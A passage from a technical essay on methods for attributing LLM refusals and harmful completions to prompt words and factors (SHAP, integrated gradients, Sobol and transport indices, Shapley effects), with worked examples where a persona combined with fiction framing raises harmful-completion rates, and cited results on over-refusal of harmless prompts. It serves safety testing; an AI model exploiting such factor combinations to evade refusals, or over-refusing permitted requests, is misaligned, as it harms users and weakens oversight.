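2. Replace one word with a close synonym and sample the same number of responses again. In their examples, GPT-4 suggested three synonyms for each word.
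3. Convert each response into an embedding, so that responses with similar meanings are close together.
4. Compute the *energy distance* between the two sets of responses. This is twice the average distance between a response from one set and a response from the other, minus the average distance within each set.
5. Shuffle the responses between the two sets several hundred times and see how often chance alone gives a distance as large as the real one.
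6. Average over the synonyms, and repeat for the other words.

The energy distance is easier to understand with only two kinds of response, refusals and answers, where the distance is 1 between responses of different kinds and 0 between responses of the same kind. If the model refuses the original prompt with probability p and the altered one with probability q, the energy distance is 2(p − q)². A fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 50% and a rise from 50% to 90% both give 0.32, so the experimenter has to look at the refusal rates to find the direction of the change.

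With full embeddings, the distance also reflects changes unrelated to refusal, such as a different tone. Rauba and colleagues point out that the experimenter can choose another distance, and for safety testing the difference in refusal rates is probably the best choice.

The method can miss important words when it replaces them with synonyms. Replacing "bomb" with "explosive device" leaves the request as dangerous as before, so "bomb" may get a low score even if the model would answer a prompt that didn't mention a bomb. The method measures sensitivity to the choice of word, not to whether the thing is mentioned at all.

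Rauba and colleagues compared how seven models ranked the words of a prompt and found little agreement. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest between any two models was 0.44. They take this as evidence that the models are sensitive to different words. Chance may explain part of the disagreement, since none of the five top-ranked words in their medical example had a statistically significant effect.

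Low agreement between models makes it harder to explain a closed model by studying an open one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested this approach on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The median agreement between two models' scores was 0.45 for deletions of whole sentences and 0.17 for deletions of single words. The models mostly matched in how much each deletion disturbed their internal state, but not in whether it pushed them towards yes or no.

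The methods also differ greatly in cost. For a prompt of 20 one-token words:

| Method | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient times input | Model internals | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Model internals | 50 forward and 50 backward passes |
| Deletion | Token probabilities | 21 forward passes |
| Shapley values, exact | Token probabilities | 1,048,576 forward passes |
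| Shapley values, 100 random orders | Token probabilities | About 1,900 forward passes |
| Distribution-based sensitivity analysis, 3 synonyms, 40 samples | Responses only | 2,440 responses |

The last row requires more computation than it appears to, because a model needs a forward pass for every token it generates. At 256 tokens per response, the limit that Rauba and colleagues set, 2,440 responses could take over 600,000 passes. Anyone studying only refusals can stop each response after a sentence or two.

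### Do the scores match what people expect?

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, compared three of these methods on refusals. Their test set, XSB, contains 340 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 240 harmful ones. Each prompt is labelled with the words likely to trigger a refusal, such as "strangle" in a question about tangled Christmas lights. They computed attributions for Llama-3.1-8B and checked how well the top-scoring tokens matched these labels. SHAP scored 0.82, integrated gradients 0.76 and ablation 0.71.

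These figures measure agreement with people's guesses about the model. A fixed list of alarming words might also score well, even though it contains no information about the model. The guesses can't all be right either. Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 91.6% of the harmless prompts, so in most of those cases the word that was supposed to trigger a refusal did not.

Scoring a method against human labels could also penalize it for a correct attribution. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) pooled attributions over many false refusals and found that Qwen and Gemma models frequently reacted to "sneak" and to "ians", a fragment from the end of words like "librarians". Few people would list "ians" as a trigger, so if it does make a model refuse, a method that finds it would be marked wrong despite discovering something useful.

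Yuan and colleagues then reduced false refusals by using the words SHAP found. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore these words raised the share of harmless prompts it answered from 91.6% to 93.0%. Making the model pay less attention to them raised it to 96.0%, and having a language model rephrase the prompt raised it to 98.7%. Compliance with harmful prompts also rose, from 68.5% to between 70.0% and 71.5%.

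This is better evidence than the match with human labels, because the study changed something and observed the result. But it doesn't establish whether SHAP picked the right words. Rephrasing changes the whole sentence, and reducing attention to any small set of words might make refusals less likely. The study lacks a control that repeats the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen words.

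### Testing attributions by intervention

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of control, but on parts of the model rather than words of the prompt. The researchers looked for *neuron rows* that make the model comply with harmful requests. A neuron row is a group of weights that produces one number inside the model. Their target was the average logit of tokens that begin refusals minus the average logit of tokens that begin compliant answers. They computed attributions for matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and looked for rows that promoted compliance with the harmful prompts in particular. Then they set the top-scoring rows to zero and counted refusals.

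One of their attribution methods, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, passes the target back through the network layer by layer. It found rows that affected refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. After they removed the top 2% of rows it picked, the model refused 92.6% of crime-related prompts, compared with 26.4% on average after they removed the same number of random rows from each layer.

The rows were only partly specific to harmful requests. The edited models refused few of the harmless prompts in the matched pairs, at most 8% for hate and crime. But on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are written to look dangerous, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

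Eswar and colleagues also found that different attributions can pass the same test. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation both produced refusals, yet their top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3–6%. Many different sets of rows are therefore enough to cause refusal, and finding one doesn't show that the model needs those rows to refuse. The same could happen with words. If a prompt has several triggers, two methods may each find a real one and still disagree.

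The audit also shows that a stable ranking can be wrong. One simple method ranked rows by their average activity, and its rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples correlated at 0.994. Yet removing the rows it picked reduced refusals of hateful prompts from 48.8% to 12.4%, the opposite of the intended effect.

Xie and Al-Moubayed's results were less favourable to attribution. They studied how the 2019 model GPT-2 Small represents the sentiment of film reviews. They scored internal features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, then altered each feature and measured the effect on the model's output. The three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and not significantly with their direction.

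They also tested whether SHAP and similar methods could identify which features had changed after a known edit to a sentence. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.79 when the edit added a clause expressing a sentiment, but 0.52 when it removed the one word that carried the sentiment. These results come from a small, old model that classifies reviews, and may not apply to refusals in current models. If they do, attribution will be worse at explaining a refusal caused by something missing from the prompt, such as a stated reason for asking.

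A reasonable test of a word-level attribution is to delete the three top-scoring words and compare the change in the refusal rate with the change after deleting three random words of the same kind, such as nouns. The test takes only a few more runs, and experimenters should do it before relying on any attribution.

### What reasoning models pay attention to

Yang and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out why reasoning models comply with harmful requests more often than ordinary chat models built from the same base. They attributed logit("Okay") − logit("Sorry") to the words of the prompt for the reasoning models, and logit("Sorry") − logit("Okay") for the chat models.

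When a prompt asked for a detailed bomb-making tutorial, the reasoning model's scores were concentrated on words like "Write" and "tutorial", and "bomb" scored much lower than in the chat model. Across a set of harmful prompts, the study divided the highest score of any such instruction word by the highest score of any harmful word. The ratio was 3.3 to 3.5 in reasoning models and 1.9 to 2.2 in chat models. Yang and colleagues conclude that the instruction to produce something outweighs the harmful words when a reasoning model begins to write.

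There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. The targets are opposites, so a word that pushes both models equally hard towards "Sorry" would get a positive score in the chat model and a negative one in the reasoning model. This may account for some of the difference in the ratios. The first harmful word also ranked slightly higher among the prompt's words in the reasoning models than in the chat models.

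The target is also only weakly related to whether a reasoning model eventually refuses. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning models begin nearly all their responses with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", including those that end in a refusal. The ratio was similar for prompts that the models went on to refuse (3.3) and those where they gave harmful output (3.5).

Their evidence that the first token matters is much stronger, because it comes from an intervention. They forced the model to begin its reasoning with the word "Safety", and the rate of harmful responses fell from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in another. This shows that the beginning of the response affects what follows, but not which words of the prompt determine that beginning.

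### The baseline and the space between words

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both depend on the baseline, which is the input the experimenter compares the prompt with. In the example f = x1·x2, each word gets 1/2 with the baseline (0,0). With the baseline (0,1), where the second word is already present, the first word gets 1 and the second gets 0. Both results are correct, because the first splits the effect of adding both words and the second measures the effect of adding only the first word.

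For prompt factors, a natural baseline is the same prompt with the factor at its neutral level, such as "I live in a medium-sized town" in place of "I am a nurse". The scores then account for the difference between these two prompts, which is usually what the experimenter wants to know. A baseline of padding tokens would instead compare a real prompt with gibberish.

Integrated gradients requires the two prompts to have the same number of tokens, so that each token has a counterpart. Yang and colleagues paired harmful prompts with harmless rewrites in their search for model components, and dropped the pairs whose lengths differed. Adjusting the neutral sentence until the lengths match would avoid losing data.

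The line from the baseline to the prompt also passes through embeddings that belong to no real token. The point halfway between "town" and "nurse", for example, is not a word, and the model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it responds to real words. The plain gradient has a similar problem, because it describes the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, while the smallest possible edit to a word replaces one token with another.

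Deletion has a similar weakness, since removing "process" from "How do I kill a process?" leaves a question that people don't normally ask. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), gradients don't predict the effects of edits that people would make, while masking gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. The paper's solution is to include masked text in training, which doesn't help someone testing a finished model. That person can instead keep the prompt natural by replacing words with others that fit the sentence.

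### Theoretical limits

Some of these problems have no general solution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, methods that are both complete and *linear* can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

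This can happen with a single input. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x². Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so by completeness x has a score of 1 for both functions. But at x = 1, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −2. Increasing x slightly would raise f and lower g, and the score does not indicate which will happen.

Two other results concern different goals:

- Fokkema et al. (2023) consider attributions that are meant to help people get a different outcome, for instance by showing a user what to change so that the model stops refusing. They prove that no method giving a single attribution can always do this and also remain stable when the input changes slightly.
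- *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with features that are strongly correlated. Equally good models can rely on different ones, and the paper proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. This matters most to somebody who wants a ranking of words to survive the next retraining.

These theorems all show that a method can fail, but not how often it does. Attribution sometimes works well, as it did in Eswar and colleagues' test. Each result also has a workaround. Fokkema et al. suggest giving several attributions instead of one, which would suit a prompt where removing either of two words prevents the refusal. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging over many models, which gives correlated features similar scores but no longer ranks them against each other.

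*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether the model would still refuse without the word "kill", for example, an experimenter can remove the word and count refusals. This approach seems right for most safety work. The plain gradient works well only for questions about tiny changes, which rarely arise with words.

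The LessWrong post *Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method* defends integrated gradients, arguing that it takes less compute than ablation and rests on sensible axioms. It concedes that people disagree about which axioms to require, and that the most widely accepted ones allow a whole class of methods. The compute argument is strong for long prompts, where 50 steps are far fewer than thousands of deletions, but for a 20-token prompt, deletion takes less compute.

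*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients may therefore pick the same word because the methods are alike, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than a deletion test would be.

### Factors that no single word expresses

Adding up token scores works best for a factor that has its own words, like a persona stated in one sentence. Even then, the sum may miss some of the factor's effect. If "nurse" makes the model treat a later question about insulin doses as legitimate, integrated gradients will divide the credit between "nurse" and "insulin", and the sum over the persona sentence will include only part of it. When the persona is "none", the prompt has no persona tokens to score.

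Deleting tokens from a Swahili prompt cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the request, because every token carries both the language and some of the meaning. The sum over all the tokens is the score of the entire prompt, which still mixes the two effects. The tokens usually cannot be paired with those of an English translation, the obvious baseline, because the translation has a different number of tokens in a different order.

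The effect of context length is hard to attribute because it is spread over so many tokens. Suppose 10,000 tokens of padding together lower the refusal score by 1. Each token then accounts for about 0.0001, and deleting one will have no visible effect. Summing the scores also adds up their errors. If each token's score is off by 0.001 at random, the total error is about 0.1, which is tolerable, but if they are all off in the same direction, it is 10, ten times the effect itself.

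Existing tests suggest that attribution works poorly in such cases. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared its new method with many others on Llama-3.1-8B by masking the tokens that each ranked highest. On film reviews, where many words contribute to the sentiment, all the other methods, including integrated gradients, did much worse.

Changing the whole factor at once is better. The experimenter can run the prompt in Swahili and in English, or with and without padding, and compare refusal rates. This gives a clear answer, but only for one base request with one persona and one framing.

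## Dividing the variation in outputs among the factors

A global analysis compares a model's responses across all the cells and expresses the differences as shares of the outcome's *variance*, its average squared distance from the mean. If the factors are independent, the variance splits exactly into a part for each factor and a part for each combination of factors.

### A worked example

Suppose a study has two factors, each with two equally likely levels. The persona is either absent or a nurse, and the framing is either plain or a scene in a novel. The table shows how often the model gives a harmful completion.

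| | No persona | Nurse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Scene in a novel | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

These are the true rates, so chance variation between replicates plays no part yet. The experimenter rewrites each rate as a sum:

rate = overall mean + persona effect + framing effect + interaction

A persona's effect is its average minus the overall mean, which is 0.02 − 0.12 = −0.10 without a persona and 0.22 − 0.12 = +0.10 for the nurse. The framing effects are also −0.10 for the plain prompt and +0.10 for the novel. The interaction is what remains of a cell's value after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. It is 0.42 − 0.12 − 0.10 − 0.10 = +0.10 for the nurse in a novel, +0.10 for the plain prompt with no persona, and −0.10 in the other two cells.

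Three of the rates lie 0.10 below the mean and one lies 0.30 above it, so the variance is (3 × 0.01 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.03. The effects of persona, framing and their interaction are each always +0.10 or −0.10, so each has a variance of 0.01 and accounts for one third of the total.

The nurse persona and the novel setting change the output only when they appear together. Each still has a separate effect in this calculation, because a factor's separate effect is an average over the levels of the other factor, and half of the nurse prompts are set in a novel. A persona can therefore account for a third of the variance even if it has no effect in a plain prompt.

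### Why the parts add up

The same steps work for any number of factors. Let Y be the outcome, here the rate in a cell, and let X_1, X_2 and so on be the factors. E means an average, V means a variance, and a vertical bar means "given". Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, set out the pieces like this:

f_0 = E(Y)

f_i = E(Y | X_i) − f_0

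f_ij = E(Y | X_i, X_j) − f_i − f_j − f_0

Each larger combination also has a piece, which contains what the smaller ones don't account for. Four factors give 15 pieces besides the mean: four for single factors, six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four together.

To get the variance, one adds up the pieces, squares the sum and takes the average. This produces the square of every piece and also the products of different pieces, such as persona effect × framing effect. If persona and framing are independent, the average of that product is the product of the two averages, and both are zero. The product of the persona effect and the interaction also averages to zero, because for any one persona the interaction averages to zero over the framings (+0.10 and −0.10 in the example). Only the squares are left:

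V(Y) = sum of V(f_i) + sum of V(f_ij) + … + V(f_12…d)

where d is the number of factors. Sobol' (2001) divides each term by V(Y) to get shares that are never negative and add up to 1.

With many factors there are too many shares to read, so most studies report two numbers for each factor. The *first-order index* is

S_i = V[E(Y | X_i)] / V(Y)

and the *total index* is

T_i = E[V(Y | all factors but i)] / V(Y).

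To compute a factor's first-order index, S, the experimenter averages the outcome at each level of the factor, takes the variance of those averages, and divides it by the total variance of the outcome. The persona averages are 0.02 and 0.22, and their variance is 0.01. The total variance is 0.03, so S is 0.01 / 0.03 = 1/3.

To compute a factor's total index, T, the experimenter holds every other factor fixed, takes the variance from changing that factor alone, averages it over the settings of the others, and divides by the total variance. Under the plain framing, changing the persona doesn't affect the rate, so the variance is zero. In the novel, the rates are 0.02 and 0.42, so the variance is 0.04. The average of the two variances is 0.02, and dividing by the total variance of 0.03 gives T = 2/3. This is the sum of the persona's own third and the interaction's third.

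An interaction counts towards the total index of every factor in it, so the total indices can add up to more than 1 (here they add up to 4/3). The first-order indices add up to 1 at most. Both kinds of index are simple to calculate when every cell's rate is known, but a study that runs only some of the cells needs special estimators.

### What each index tells a tester

Mazo and Tournier (2024), in *An inference method for global sensitivity analysis*, interpret the first-order index as the reduction in variance expected from fixing a factor. In safety testing, the index for language, for example, measures how well language alone predicts the harmful rate. If this index is high, the overall harmful rate is not very informative, and the tester should report a rate for each language.

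The total index is more useful for deciding which factors to leave out. It is zero only if the outcome doesn't depend on the factor, so a tester loses little by holding a factor at one level if its total index is near zero. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), also by Hart and Gremaud, describes the index as the squared error of the best prediction that ignores the factor, as a share of the variance. If the persona is ignored, the best guess is 0.02 for plain prompts and 0.22 for prompts set in a novel. The first guess is always right and the second is always off by 0.20, so the average squared error is 0.02, which is two thirds of the variance and matches the persona's total index.

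A factor's first-order and total indices can differ greatly. Suppose that, in the earlier specification with four factors and 600 cells, the model always gives a harmful completion in one cell and never in the other 599. All four first-order indices are then below 1%, while the total indices are between 75% and 84%. A tester who computed only first-order indices might conclude that none of the factors matters.

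Both indices are shares of the variance, so they don't show how large the variance is. If the harmful rate is 0.001 without a persona and 0.003 with one, and nothing else has any effect, the persona's indices are both 1. The tester should always report the rates alongside the indices.

### Analysis of variance

For categorical factors, this division is the standard textbook analysis of variance (ANOVA). ANOVA subtracts the overall mean from each level's average, squares the difference and sums it over all observations to get the factor's *sum of squares*. If every cell has the same number of observations, dividing this by the total sum of squares gives the first-order index. Jansen (1999) calls the formulas for splitting a simulator's output and its variance the ANOVA decomposition. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) relates Sobol indices to the random factors used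 in experimental design. An experimenter should treat base requests as random factors.

The main difference is how people use the results. Textbook ANOVA usually tests whether an effect is zero, and in a large enough experiment even a trivial effect is statistically significant. In the regression by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, every coefficient for wording was significant, although wording was the least important of their four factors.

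Several recent studies of language models use ANOVA in this way. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) fitted a regression that predicts the logit of a model's next token from the prompt template and the question, then divided up the sum of squares. The template accounted for more of it than the question did in every model except the two smaller versions of GPT-2. As with any choice of levels, that result depends on how much the templates and the questions each varied.

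*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, used seven factors, including language, persona and the wording of the instructions. It merged nested factors into single ones, because a regression cannot separate the effect of a level from the effects of wordings that occur only with that level. It then divided the variation in outputs into a part explained by the factors and a residual. What such a residual contains depends on which interactions the ANOVA included. If the ANOVA included only main effects, the residual contains all the interactions, which are easy to mistake for noise.

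*Brittlebench* uses two factors, the test question and the way its text was altered, for example with typos or extra spaces. The share it reports for alterations is

E[V(Y | question)] / V(Y)

which has the form of a total index. It came to about half in most of the open-weight models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. Because it is a total index, it includes interactions between alterations and questions. Suppose typos make a model fail 50 questions it used to get right and pass 50 it used to fail. Its accuracy stays the same, so the first-order index for typos is zero, but the total index is well above zero. The finding that alterations account for half of the variance therefore means that they change which questions the model gets right. It doesn't mean that any one kind of alteration lowers the score by a lot, although the study found separately that some do.

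### Changing only the weights

In the worked example, each framing made up half of the prompts. Now suppose that only 10% of prompts are set in a novel, while the four rates stay the same.

The nurse's average falls to 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.06, compared with 0.02 without a persona. The variance of those two averages is 0.0004, and the variance of all the rates is now 0.0076, so the persona's first-order index falls from 0.33 to 0.05. The rate for prompts with a nurse in a novel is still 0.42, but these now make up 5% of prompts instead of 25%.

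| Prompts set in a novel | Persona, first-order | Framing, first-order | Interaction | Persona, total | Framing, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

Framing looks more important than persona at 10% and less important at 90%, where it explains little because it hardly varies. In general, making a factor's risky level rarer raises that factor's share of the variation relative to the shares of the factors it interacts with.

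Total indices are steadier in this example, but they still vary. The persona's total index stays above 0.5 throughout, while the framing's falls from 0.95 to 0.18.

Engineers have the same problem, since they rarely know the exact distribution of a simulator's inputs. In *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, Hart and Gremaud cite earlier work in which changing the distributions of single inputs reordered the indices. Their own method finds the small change to the distribution that would alter an index most, then recomputes the index for that change by reweighting the existing runs, so no new runs are needed. One of their two papers changes each input's distribution separately, and the other also allows the inputs to become dependent.

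Their mathematics assumes numerical inputs, but reweighting is even simpler with categories. A tester who thinks that between 5% and 30% of harmful requests involve fiction can recompute the indices across that range and report the highest and lowest value of each. If the factors keep the same ranking across the range, the exact weights don't matter much.

Reweighting makes the estimates noisier, because a level that supplied few of the responses may end up with most of the weight. Hart and Gremaud suggest accepting only changes that increase the standard deviation of the estimates by no more than about half.

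Fort, Klein and Lagnoux (2020), in *Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces*, also describe what they call second-level sensitivity analysis, which studies sensitivity to the input distributions rather than to the inputs themselves. A tester could use it to decide whether it is more urgent to learn how often attackers use fiction or how often they write in Swahili.

It would help if studies published the rate in every cell along with the indices. A reader with different weights could then recompute everything.

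### The optimal-transport index

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues rank models, tasks, personas and wordings using an index that Borgonovo, Figalli and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Global Sensitivity Analysis Via Optimal Transport*. The ranking does not use Sobol indices.

Optimal transport measures the difference between two probability distributions by the least movement needed to turn one into the other, where moving some probability counts as the amount times the squared distance. Here, one is the distribution of outcomes over all prompts, and the other is the distribution for prompts with a certain level of a factor, such as the nurse persona. The index averages this difference over the factor's levels and divides the average by its largest possible value. It runs from 0, when the factor and the outcome are independent, to 1, when the factor determines the outcome completely.

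Suppose the outcome is 1 for a harmful completion and 0 for anything else. In the original example, 12% of all responses are harmful, and 22% of those to the nurse are. To turn one distribution into the other, one has to move 10% of the probability from 0 to 1. The distance is 1, so the cost is 0.10. Without a persona 2% of responses are harmful, and the cost is again 0.10. For a yes-or-no outcome, then, the cost is just the absolute difference between two rates. If p is the overall rate, the two indices are:

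transport index = average of |rate at level − p| / (2p(1 − p))

first-order Sobol index = average of (rate at level − p)² / (p(1 − p))

The variance of a single yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), or 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106. This is larger than the 0.03 used earlier because it includes the chance variation between responses to the same prompt. The persona's transport index is 0.10 / 0.211 = 0.47. Its first-order Sobol index is 0.01 / 0.106 = 0.09, compared with 0.33 for the cell rates.

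For the same model and prompts, the index for persona is 0.47, 0.33 or 0.09, depending on which index is used and whether the denominator includes chance variation. A transport index of 0.47 doesn't mean that persona explains 47% of the variation in outputs, and it isn't comparable with a Sobol index from another study.

The two indices can also rank factors differently, because the Sobol index squares differences and so gives more weight to large ones. Suppose the overall harmful rate is 0.14. Language has ten equally common levels, with a rate of 0.50 in one language and 0.10 in the other nine. Persona has two equally common levels, with rates of 0.04 and 0.24. The average squared difference from the overall rate is 0.0144 for language and 0.0100 for persona, so language has the higher Sobol index. The average absolute difference is 0.072 for language and 0.100 for persona, so persona has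 the higher transport index. The Sobol ranking seems preferable here for safety testing, since one very unsafe language is usually a bigger worry than a moderate difference between personas.

The transport index can detect effects on graded harm scores that the first-order Sobol index misses. Suppose that every response scores 0.5 without a persona, while with a persona half score 0 and half score 1. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so the first-order Sobol index is zero, even though the persona has made fully harmful responses possible. The transport index is 0.5. *gsaot* (Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2025), which describes software for computing the transport index, splits it into a part for changes in the mean, a part for changes in the spread and a remainder. The part for the mean is half the corresponding Sobol index, so it is zero here.

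With a yes-or-no outcome this advantage disappears, because the rate determines the whole distribution, so either index is zero exactly when the other is. Both are also zero for a factor that matters only in combination with others. Suppose the four rates in the example were 0.02, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.02, so that the nurse and the novel each raised the rate alone but cancelled each other out together. Every row and column would then average 0.22, and both factors would get zero on both indices, although their total indices for the cell rates would be 1. An experimenter can guard against this by also computing the transport index for pairs of factors, treating each combination of levels as one level.

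An estimated transport index is never quite zero, even for a factor with no effect, because taking absolute values stops chance differences between levels from cancelling out. *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture* (2026), a study of climate policy, therefore adds a dummy factor unrelated to the output and computes its index as a baseline. For prompts, the experimenter could label each one at random with one of 15 colours, to match the 15 levels of persona. If persona doesn't score clearly higher than colour, there is no evidence that persona matters.

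### What dependent factors break

If an experimenter runs every combination of factor levels equally often, the factors are independent. They usually aren't independent in logs of real conversations, or when the experimenter weights the combinations to match those logs.

Suppose half of all prompts are role-plays, and 80% of the role-plays are long, compared with 20% of the other prompts. The model gives harmful completions to 42% of role-plays and 2% of other prompts, regardless of length. The variance of these rates across prompts is 0.04.

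Role-play accounts for all of the variance, so its first-order index is 1. But long prompts are mostly role-plays, so their average harmful rate is 0.34, against 0.10 for short ones. The variance of these two averages is 0.0144, which gives length a first-order index of 0.36. The two indices now add up to 1.36, so they are not shares of the variance. The products of the two effects no longer average to zero, because a positive role-play effect tends to occur with a positive length effect.

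The total index can instead understate the effect of a factor that is correlated with another. Length correctly has a total index of zero, since changing the length of a role-play has no effect. But role-play has a total index of 0.64, which is lower than its first-order index, because a prompt's length partly predicts whether it is a role-play. This can't happen with independent factors. If every role-play were long and every other prompt short, both factors would have a first-order index of 1 and a total index of 0.

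The transport index can also be positive for a factor that doesn't affect the model's output. Borgonovo and colleagues show that the index is well defined for dependent inputs, but that only means one can compute it. In the role-play example, it is 0.58 for role-play and 0.35 for length, which has no effect.

Impossible combinations cause a worse problem, because they can make a factor that raises the harmful rate appear to lower it. For example, the sixteen-year-old persona can't occur with the framing that mentions twenty years as a surgeon. Suppose a third of prompts have the persona, a third have the framing, and a third have neither, with harmful rates of 0.12, 0.32 and 0.02. Compared with a neutral prompt, the persona raises the rate by 10 percentage points. But the prompts without the persona include all those with the surgeon framing, so their average rate is (0.32 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.17,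 and the persona appears to lower the rate by 5 percentage points.

Statisticians have extended ANOVA to dependent factors, but Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, point out that the extension doesn't work when some combinations of factor values never occur, and that it can give a factor negative importance. A factor that affects the outcome can then rank below one that has no effect.

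### Shapley effects

Owen and Prieur recommend *Shapley effects* instead. These work like the Shapley values for words, but they divide up the variance in outputs over a population of prompts. A factor's Shapley effect is the extra variance explained by learning its level, averaged over all the orders in which the factors' levels could be learned.

The role-play example has only two orders. Role-play explains 1 if it comes first and 0.64 if it comes after length, so its Shapley effect is 0.82. Length explains 0.36 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after role-play, so its effect is 0.18. The effects add up to 1. They can't be negative, because learning more about a prompt can't reduce the variance one can explain.

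Shapley effects can also be computed when some combinations of inputs are impossible. Owen and Prieur derive a formula for two binary inputs that never occur together, such as a sea turtle being male and carrying eggs. Applied to the surgeon framing and the sixteen-year-old persona, which also can't occur together, the formula attributes 93% of the variation to the framing and 7% to the persona.

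When factors are independent, each one's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus half of each two-way interaction involving it, a third of each three-way one, and so on. It lies between the first-order and total indices. In the nurse example, persona and framing each get 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Like the word-level values, these effects don't show the interaction separately.

The other objection is that length gets 18% although the model ignores it. Owen and Prieur give a similar example and prove that if each of two inputs determines the other, both get the same Shapley effect. They consider this reasonable, since the two inputs then predict the output equally well. For prompts, whether it is reasonable depends on the purpose of the analysis. Length is informative for a filter that flags risky conversations, but a developer who wants to repair the model would waste effort on it.

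*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares Shapley effects with an approach that reports two versions of each index. The "full" version includes the variation a factor shares with the others, and the "independent" version leaves it out. For length, the first-order indices would be 0.36 (full) and 0 (independent). This pair is probably more useful to a safety tester than the single Shapley effect of 0.18, because it shows that length predicts harm only through its link with role-play.

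Shapley effects are also harder to estimate. The usual shortcut for independent factors takes two random prompts and swaps some of their levels. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains that when factors are dependent, the swapped prompt no longer comes from the right population. For example, it could describe a sixteen-year-old surgeon. The experimenter has to draw the new levels from those that occur alongside the unchanged levels, which requires knowing how often each combination occurs. A study that has already run all the cells can skip this sampling, because the experimenter can directly compute the variance that each subset of factors explains from the rates and weights.

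## How local and global results are related, and when they disagree

A local attribution may show that the word "nurse" had no influence on one response, while a global analysis of the same model ranks persona as the most important factor. Both can be correct, because local and global methods differ in three ways.

Attribution methods usually score the tokens in one prompt, while global methods score factors across a population of prompts. A global index squares a factor's effects and averages them over the levels of the other factors, which removes their sign. For example, a total index of 2/3 for persona doesn't show whether nurses get more or fewer harmful completions. An attribution shows the direction, but only for its own prompt.

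An experimenter can make the units match by changing the whole persona sentence at once instead of scoring its words. The results can still disagree because of the other two differences.

### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest local test starts from a neutral prompt and changes one factor at a time, resetting each before changing the next. In the earlier two-by-two example, the harmful rate was 42% for a nurse asking for a scene in a novel and 2% in the other three cells. Adding only the nurse or only the novel to the neutral prompt leaves the rate at 2%, so the experimenter concludes that neither factor matters, although each has a total index of 2/3. Even a thousand replicates of these three prompts wouldn't reveal the effect, because the test never combines the nurse with the novel.

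The same test gives different answers from other starting points:

| Starting prompt | Effect of changing the persona | Effect of changing the framing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no persona | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, nurse | 0 | +0.40 |
| Novel, no persona | +0.40 | 0 |
| Novel, nurse | −0.40 | −0.40 |

A tester who starts from the nurse in the novel finds that both factors are decisive. If a tester can use only one starting point, a prompt that has already produced a harmful completion is therefore usually more informative than a neutral one. However, the tester will still miss factors that are each enough on their own, because removing one leaves the other in place.

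*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show how much of the input space a one-at-a-time test leaves out. With three numerical inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, because every tested point lies within the sphere that just touches the cube's faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten inputs the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

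When the factors are categorical, one can count cells instead. In the 600-cell specification, a one-at-a-time test covers the neutral cell and the 16 cells that differ from it in one factor. It leaves out the other 583 cells, including 240 that differ from the neutral cell in all four factors.

Saltelli and colleagues point out that one-at-a-time tests are adequate if the model is linear. For categorical factors, the equivalent condition is that the factors don't interact, so that adding the nurse changes the rate by the same amount in every framing. An experimenter has to test some combinations to find out whether this holds. Even so, in 57 of the 280 highly cited papers that Saltelli and colleagues reviewed, researchers had changed one factor at a time in a clearly nonlinear model. Researchers like this method partly because the results are easy to interpret, since any change in the output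 must come from the one factor they changed.

### A decisive word that hardly matters overall

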